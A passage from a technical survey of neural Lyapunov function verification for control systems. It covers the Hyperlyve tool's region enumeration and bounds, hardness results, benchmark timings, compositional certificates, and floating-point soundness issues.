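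| Wang and colleagues | larger inscribed cube | decrease after each expansion, for a network model of the dynamics |
| LyZNet | no growth stage, solves Zubov's equation | convergence to the equilibrium, after training |
| Two-stage method | Zubov's equation and an expanding box | practical stability with up to four states, after training |
| Neural-NPV | lower V at random states | nothing formal |
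| Tariq and colleagues | no growth stage, solves a one-step equation | convergence for plane rotations only, assuming local stability |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | rings around the trained box | practical stability, ring by ring |

If a method proves each enlargement before starting the next, it can stop early and still have a valid region, but every expansion has to wait for the verifier. The methods of Wang and colleagues and of Ledesma Martin and Pauli work this way, and their largest systems have four and two states, respectively. The two-stage method postpones the proof until the region has grown, so a slow verifier doesn't delay the growth. This let it handle systems with six and twelve states, although α,β-CROWN could not verify the full estimated regions.

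## Exact verification of ReLU networks and the limits of scale in 2026

The two-stage method could enlarge regions faster than any verifier could certify them. One response is to choose a V that is easier to verify. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a ReLU network, as Dai and colleagues had done, but only for V. The dynamics keep their original equations, and the controller can be a tanh network. The tool, also called Hyperlyve, runs the usual learner-verifier loop in continuous time. It takes an already trained controller and searches only for V.

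### A four-neuron network, worked out

A ReLU network V is linear on each of its flat-sided regions, so ∇V is constant within each region. Within a region, all the nonlinearity in V' = ∇V·f therefore comes from f.

Take the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y from the first section, on the box where x and y lie between −3 and 3. Let

V = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) + c·ReLU(y) + d·ReLU(−y),

with all four weights equal to 1, so that V = |x| + |y|. The neurons switch on and off along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, which cut the box into four squares.

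Checking that V is positive takes only nine evaluations. A linear function on a square has its lowest value at a corner, and the corners of the four squares are the nine points whose coordinates are each −3, 0 or 3. V is zero at the origin and at least 3 at the other eight, so it is positive at every state except the origin.

The equilibrium must be a corner of some region, because a function that is linear on each region can't have an isolated minimum anywhere else. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by fixing the biases of the first layer at zero, so that all its boundaries pass through the origin. They also shift the output after each round of training to make V(0) exactly zero.

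The decrease condition needs one check per square.

| Square | V' | Largest V' when all weights are 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper right | a·x(y − 1) − c·y | 3, at (3, 3) |
| Upper left | b·\|x\|(y − 1) − c·y | 3, at (−3, 3) |
| Lower right | a·x(y − 1) + d·y | 0, at the origin only |
| Lower left | b·\|x\|(y − 1) + d·y | 0, at the origin only |

The two lower squares pass and the two upper ones fail.

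### One counterexample from each failing region

Hyperlyve returns a counterexample from every failing region, in this case (3, 3) and (−3, 3). Most earlier verifiers stopped at the first counterexample they found.

Suppose the learner receives only (3, 3), where the violation is 6a − 3c. A gradient step of size 0.07 lowers a to 0.58 and raises c to 1.21, which brings V' at (3, 3) down to −0.15. But b hasn't changed, and V' at (−3, 3) is still positive, at 2.37, so the next check fails again. If the learner receives both counterexamples, the same step gives a = b = 0.58 and c = 1.42. V' is then −0.78 at both states, and V passes on the whole box. The two upper squares share the weight c but not a and b, so training on one square can leave most of the violation in the other.

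In the experiments, finding more than one counterexample per round mattered most early in training. For an early candidate on the Lorenz system, Yarbrough and colleagues' verifier, Hyperlyve, found the first counterexample in about two seconds, as other verifiers did, and had found 221 after 12 seconds. For a robot arm, an early candidate failed in 545 regions and a late one in a single region. Finding that region took Hyperlyve 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN 53 minutes. The experiments don't include a run that trains on only one counterexample per round, so they don't show how many rounds the extra counterexamples save.

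### Listing the regions of a deep network

With more layers, the boundaries bend. If we add a second-layer neuron ReLU(|x| + |y| − 3) to the example, its input is linear on each of the four squares, so it cuts each square along a diagonal. The four diagonals form a diamond, and the box now has eight triangular regions.

Hyperlyve lists the regions in the same order, layer by layer:

1. Find one region of the first layer from a sampled state.
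2. Cross each of its sides in turn. Crossing a side switches every neuron whose boundary lies along it, so crossing x = 0 in the example switches two neurons at once.
3. Use a small linear program to find the largest ball that fits in the new region. If the ball is too small, skip the region. Otherwise compute its sides and corners, and continue from there.
4. Treat each finished region as a separate box for the next layer, and repeat.

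Regions with different parents never overlap, so many processor cores can work on them without exchanging information. On a network with eight inputs, Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million regions in 16 minutes, while two competing tools reached the one-hour limit.

### Bounds that follow the shape of a region

For the decrease condition, Hyperlyve encloses a region in a box and uses bound propagation to find a linear upper bound on V'. The maximum of this bound over the box can be much larger than its maximum over the region. Suppose the region is the triangle x + y ≤ 3 in the square [0, 3]², and the bound is x + y − 4. Its maximum over the square is 2, at the corner (3, 3), which lies outside the triangle. Over the triangle, the maximum is −1, which immediately proves the decrease condition there.

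*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes this step, which requires solving one small linear program. If the result is still not negative, the method splits the box and tries again. On a spacecraft benchmark, the maximum for one condition was +23.1 over the box and −0.82 over the true region.

The tighter bounds matter most where V barely decreases. In the robot arm's slowest region, V' came within 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ of zero. α,β-CROWN needed 36,372 pieces to verify this region, but only 1,890 when it used the exact maximum.

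The earlier version of the tool, described in *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, May 2026), had no certified bounds. It handled networks with one hidden layer and searched for the largest V' with a sampling-based optimizer. That optimizer is certain to find the maximum only as the number of samples grows without limit, so a passed check was strong evidence but not a proof.

### How hard the worst case is

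Yarbrough and colleagues show that checking positivity and checking decrease are both co-NP-complete, meaning that each problem is in co-NP and at least as hard as every other problem in that class. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has short evidence that is quick to check, but a "yes" answer may have no short proof. Here, the evidence for a "no" is a counterexample state, and evaluating V and f at that one state is enough to check it.

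The hardness argument for the decrease condition starts from a 1987 proof by Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi that it is NP-complete to decide whether a quadratic function reaches zero or more somewhere in a region with flat sides. If a network V has gradient (1, …, 1) throughout such a region, then V' is the sum of the components of f there, and one can choose the dynamics so that this sum equals the given quadratic function. A fast test of the decrease condition would therefore also solve the quadratic problem.

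The brief published proof constructs one region but doesn't show in detail that the rest of V and the dynamics can satisfy the other assumptions. The result can't cover all smooth dynamics, because the general problem is undecidable with functions such as sines. It makes most sense for quadratic dynamics, where a counterexample has a short exact description.

If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, every exact verifier will be slow on some inputs, and faster hardware can't change that. Trained networks may not be among those inputs, however. The robot arm's V had 42 neurons, which allow about 4.4 trillion on-off patterns, but it had only 3,010 regions.

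The dimension matters more than the number of neurons. In the plane, the lines from n neurons create at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, or 137 for 16 neurons. But in p dimensions, even the simple function V = |x₁| + … + |x_p| has 2^p regions. Wayment and colleagues verified it in ten dimensions, with 1,024 regions, in 115 seconds. In 30 dimensions it would have about a billion regions.

### Timings against other tools

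The next table gives the total training and verification time in seconds, averaged over successful runs with a one-hour limit. Fossil and LyZNet use dReal for verification, and the two-stage method uses α,β-CROWN. All the controllers were fixed, and the two-stage method used a GPU.

| System | States | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System from the example, x and y up to ±10 | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8 |
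| Same system, x up to ±100 | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link robot arm with neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | no valid result | 3,194 |
| Epidemic, 3 nodes | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7 |
| Epidemic, 7 nodes | 7 | 642 | not run | not run | 13 |
| Epidemic, 10 nodes | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |

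The robot arm is the most impressive result, as no other tool certified its controller, which has four layers of 64 tanh units. Checking the final V once took 143 seconds, so most of the 3,194 seconds went into repeated rounds of training and checking.

Several of the other systems are easy to prove stable by hand. The Lorenz system, for example, is tested at parameters where it isn't chaotic, and a quadratic V is a valid Lyapunov function everywhere. The table therefore mainly compares speed. The tools also solved different tasks. LyZNet and the two-stage method had to find a region of attraction, while Fossil and Hyperlyve checked a given box.

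In a more direct comparison, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, Vibecheck, checked the same ReLU networks. Vibecheck took 8 seconds on the Lorenz system, compared with Hyperlyve's 12. Neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck finished the robot arm or the epidemics with seven to ten nodes within an hour. This test suits Hyperlyve because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every boundary, and a verifier that works on the whole box has to bound those jumps together with the dynamics. When Yarbrough and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN the robot arm one region at a time, it took 2.7 hours on one processor core, compared with 7.6 hours for the whole box on a GPU. Much of the gain therefore comes from dividing the problem along V's boundaries.

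### The excluded neighborhoods

Yarbrough and colleagues also compare the radius of the region around the equilibrium that each tool leaves out. It is 10⁻⁶ for Hyperlyve, about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil, about 10⁻² for LyZNet and about 0.1, after rescaling, for the two-stage method. Hyperlyve can use a smaller radius because it only has to bound f, whereas the other tools have to bound the product of f and a changing gradient.

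A smaller radius doesn't always mean a stronger proof. LyZNet's local check proves convergence to the equilibrium itself, whereas Hyperlyve proves nothing within 10⁻⁶ of it. That distance is probably too small to matter for most machines, and a local check like LyZNet's would cover it.

### What a passed check proves

Li and colleagues state Lyapunov's theorem only for sets that trajectories can't leave, and the first section showed that a box need not be such a set. Yarbrough and colleagues conclude that the system is asymptotically stable throughout the checked box and count the whole box as certified, but that conclusion is too strong in general.

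The same happens with the four-neuron network. After training, V decreases everywhere in the box except at the origin. But at the corner (3, 3), x' is 6, so the state leaves the box immediately, and x climbs to about 7.4 before it turns back. The trajectory in the first section reaches x ≈ 137, so it leaves both of the larger boxes in the table.

The certified ROA is again a sublevel set that fits inside the box, and Hyperlyve already computes what is needed to find it. V is linear on each region, so its minimum on the surface of the box occurs at a corner of some region. In the example, that minimum is 1.74, at (±3, 0), and the certified set is a kite that covers about 25 percent of the box. The volumes of Hyperlyve's boxes are therefore not comparable with those of the ROAs from LyZNet or the two-stage method.

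The epidemic model is an exception. Each state variable is the infected share of one node, which can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so trajectories never leave the box. The check therefore covers the whole box except the tiny excluded neighborhood.

Another problem is that the definition Yarbrough and colleagues use requires only V' ≤ 0, which gives stability but not convergence. For example, the undamped oscillator x' = y, y' = −x keeps x² + y² constant and circles forever. Their test is stricter, requiring V' < 0 inside every region, but it allows V' = 0 on the boundaries between regions. They argue that a trajectory can't circle along these boundaries because it would have to turn sharp corners, which smooth dynamics don't allow.

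That works in two dimensions, but in three a trajectory can circle within a single flat face. Suppose the plane z = 1 contains such a face and V increases with z on both sides of it. Under

x' = −y, y' = x, z' = −(z − 1)² − (x² + y² − 1)²,

z falls at every state near the face except on a unit circle within it, where the state goes round forever.

The actual computation avoids this problem because a region passes only if the upper bound on V' is below zero on the whole region, including its boundary, so V also decreases strictly along the boundaries. A completed check therefore proves more than the definition requires, provided the enumerator has not skipped any very thin regions.

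Hyperlyve's completeness theorem guarantees that it accepts every valid V, but assumes unlimited splitting. In practice splitting is limited, so the search can end with "unknown". Even unlimited splitting isn't enough if V' comes arbitrarily close to zero away from the equilibrium, as in the circle example, because no finite set of pieces then gives a negative upper bound on V' everywhere.

### Why ten dimensions were easier than four

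The ten-node epidemic, whose V had 107 regions, took 77 seconds. The four-state robot arm, whose V had 3,010 regions, took 53 minutes.

A two-node epidemic shows why the model is easy. Let

x' = −x + 0.5(1 − x)y, y' = −y + 0.5(1 − y)x.

With V = x + y, V' = −0.5(x + y) − xy, which is negative unless both infection levels are zero. For any number of nodes, a weighted sum of the infection levels is also a Lyapunov function whenever the linearized epidemic dies out. This V is linear on the whole box, so a single region is enough in principle.

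The network that Hyperlyve certified in ten dimensions also depends on this structure. Its first layer has only eight neurons, so V can't change along certain directions. Around an equilibrium in the middle of a box, V would be zero along those directions and the positivity check would fail. Here the equilibrium is at a corner of the box, and moving from it along those directions leaves the box because infection levels would become negative.

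Yarbrough and colleagues also verified a harder epidemic model with eight nodes, in which the infection would persist without a neural controller. This result is better evidence of scaling than the ten-node one. The network had 2,710 regions, and the check took 70 minutes on one processor core or 81 seconds on 64. α,β-CROWN took about seven hours on a GPU.

### Composing certificates for connected subsystems

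Another route to high dimensions is to avoid checking all the variables together. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, study systems made of connected parts,

x_i' = f_i(x_i) + Σ G_ij(x_i, x_j),

where f_i describes part i on its own and G_ij the influence of part j. They train a separate neural function V_i for each part without its connections. The certified set contains the states at which every V_i is at or below its own level v_i.

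To show that no trajectory leaves this set, they prove an upper bound g_ij on how much part j can add to V_i' while both parts are within their levels. They then check that

∇V_i·f_i + Σ g_ij < 0

on the outer part of each V_i's sublevel set. The first step involves two parts at a time and the second only one, so dReal never has to handle the full system.

The levels must be chosen together. Suppose two parts satisfy V₁' ≤ −2V₁ + 3V₂ and V₂' ≤ V₁ − 2V₂. If both levels are 1, V₁ may rise above its level, since −2 + 3 is positive. With levels of 1.7 and 1, the bounds on V₁' and V₂' at those levels are −0.4 and −0.3, so neither function can cross its level. Suitable levels exist if the connections are weak enough compared with each part's own decay, or more precisely, if the matrix of these rates, with its signs reversed, is a nonsingular M-matrix. Near the equilibrium, Liu and colleagues check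 this condition with quadratic functions from the linearized parts, so their proof covers the neighborhood of the equilibrium too.

Their largest verified case is a network of ten Van der Pol oscillators with 20 state variables. Each oscillator has only a few connections, with strengths between −0.1 and 0.1. Verification took 5 to 13 hours in the five successful cases. A sixth case, with more connections and a smaller neural network for each V_i, produced no certified region.

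The drawback is a smaller region, because the levels had to shrink to between 21 and 33 percent of those for the separate oscillators. If the area of each oscillator's set shrinks in proportion, even 33 percent leaves only about 0.0015 percent of the combined volume. Sum-of-squares functions did worse, with levels of 15 percent for the sparser network and 9 percent for the denser one.

This method handles twice as many dimensions as Hyperlyve does, but only for systems made of weakly connected parts that are each stable on their own. A robot arm doesn't qualify, because the motion of one link strongly affects the other.

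### Rounding errors

A proof about real numbers can fail in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, 2020) showed that a systematic search can find inputs for which rounding makes a verifier's answer wrong.

Rounding errors can occur both in the verifier's calculations and in the network as it runs in practice, and careful rounding in the verifier solves only the first problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. They built networks that behave differently on different hardware, and all the verifiers they tested missed this.

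For ordinary networks, the errors are usually tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for image classifiers that a verifier had wrongly certified as robust to small changes in the image. In single precision, he found failures for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the sizes that matter in practice. He found failures at the usual sizes only in networks he had deliberately altered to magnify rounding errors.

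These studies concern classifiers, not Lyapunov functions. Rounding in a Lyapunov function V matters only during verification, because V never runs on the robot. The controller does run on the robot, and its rounding errors act like a small error in the dynamics. These errors do no harm where V decreases by a clear margin, but they can matter near the equilibrium, where that margin shrinks towards zero.

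This makes Hyperlyve's excluded radius of 10⁻⁶ sensitive to the precision of the arithmetic. To hold the robot arm still, one motor has to cancel a gravity torque of about 53. Near 53, single-precision numbers are 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ apart, which is more than the excluded radius. Double-precision numbers are about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, which is far less than the radius. Even in double precision, a strict proof has to account for the tolerances of the linear-program solver, for example by recomputing each final bound with rounding that can only make it more conservative.
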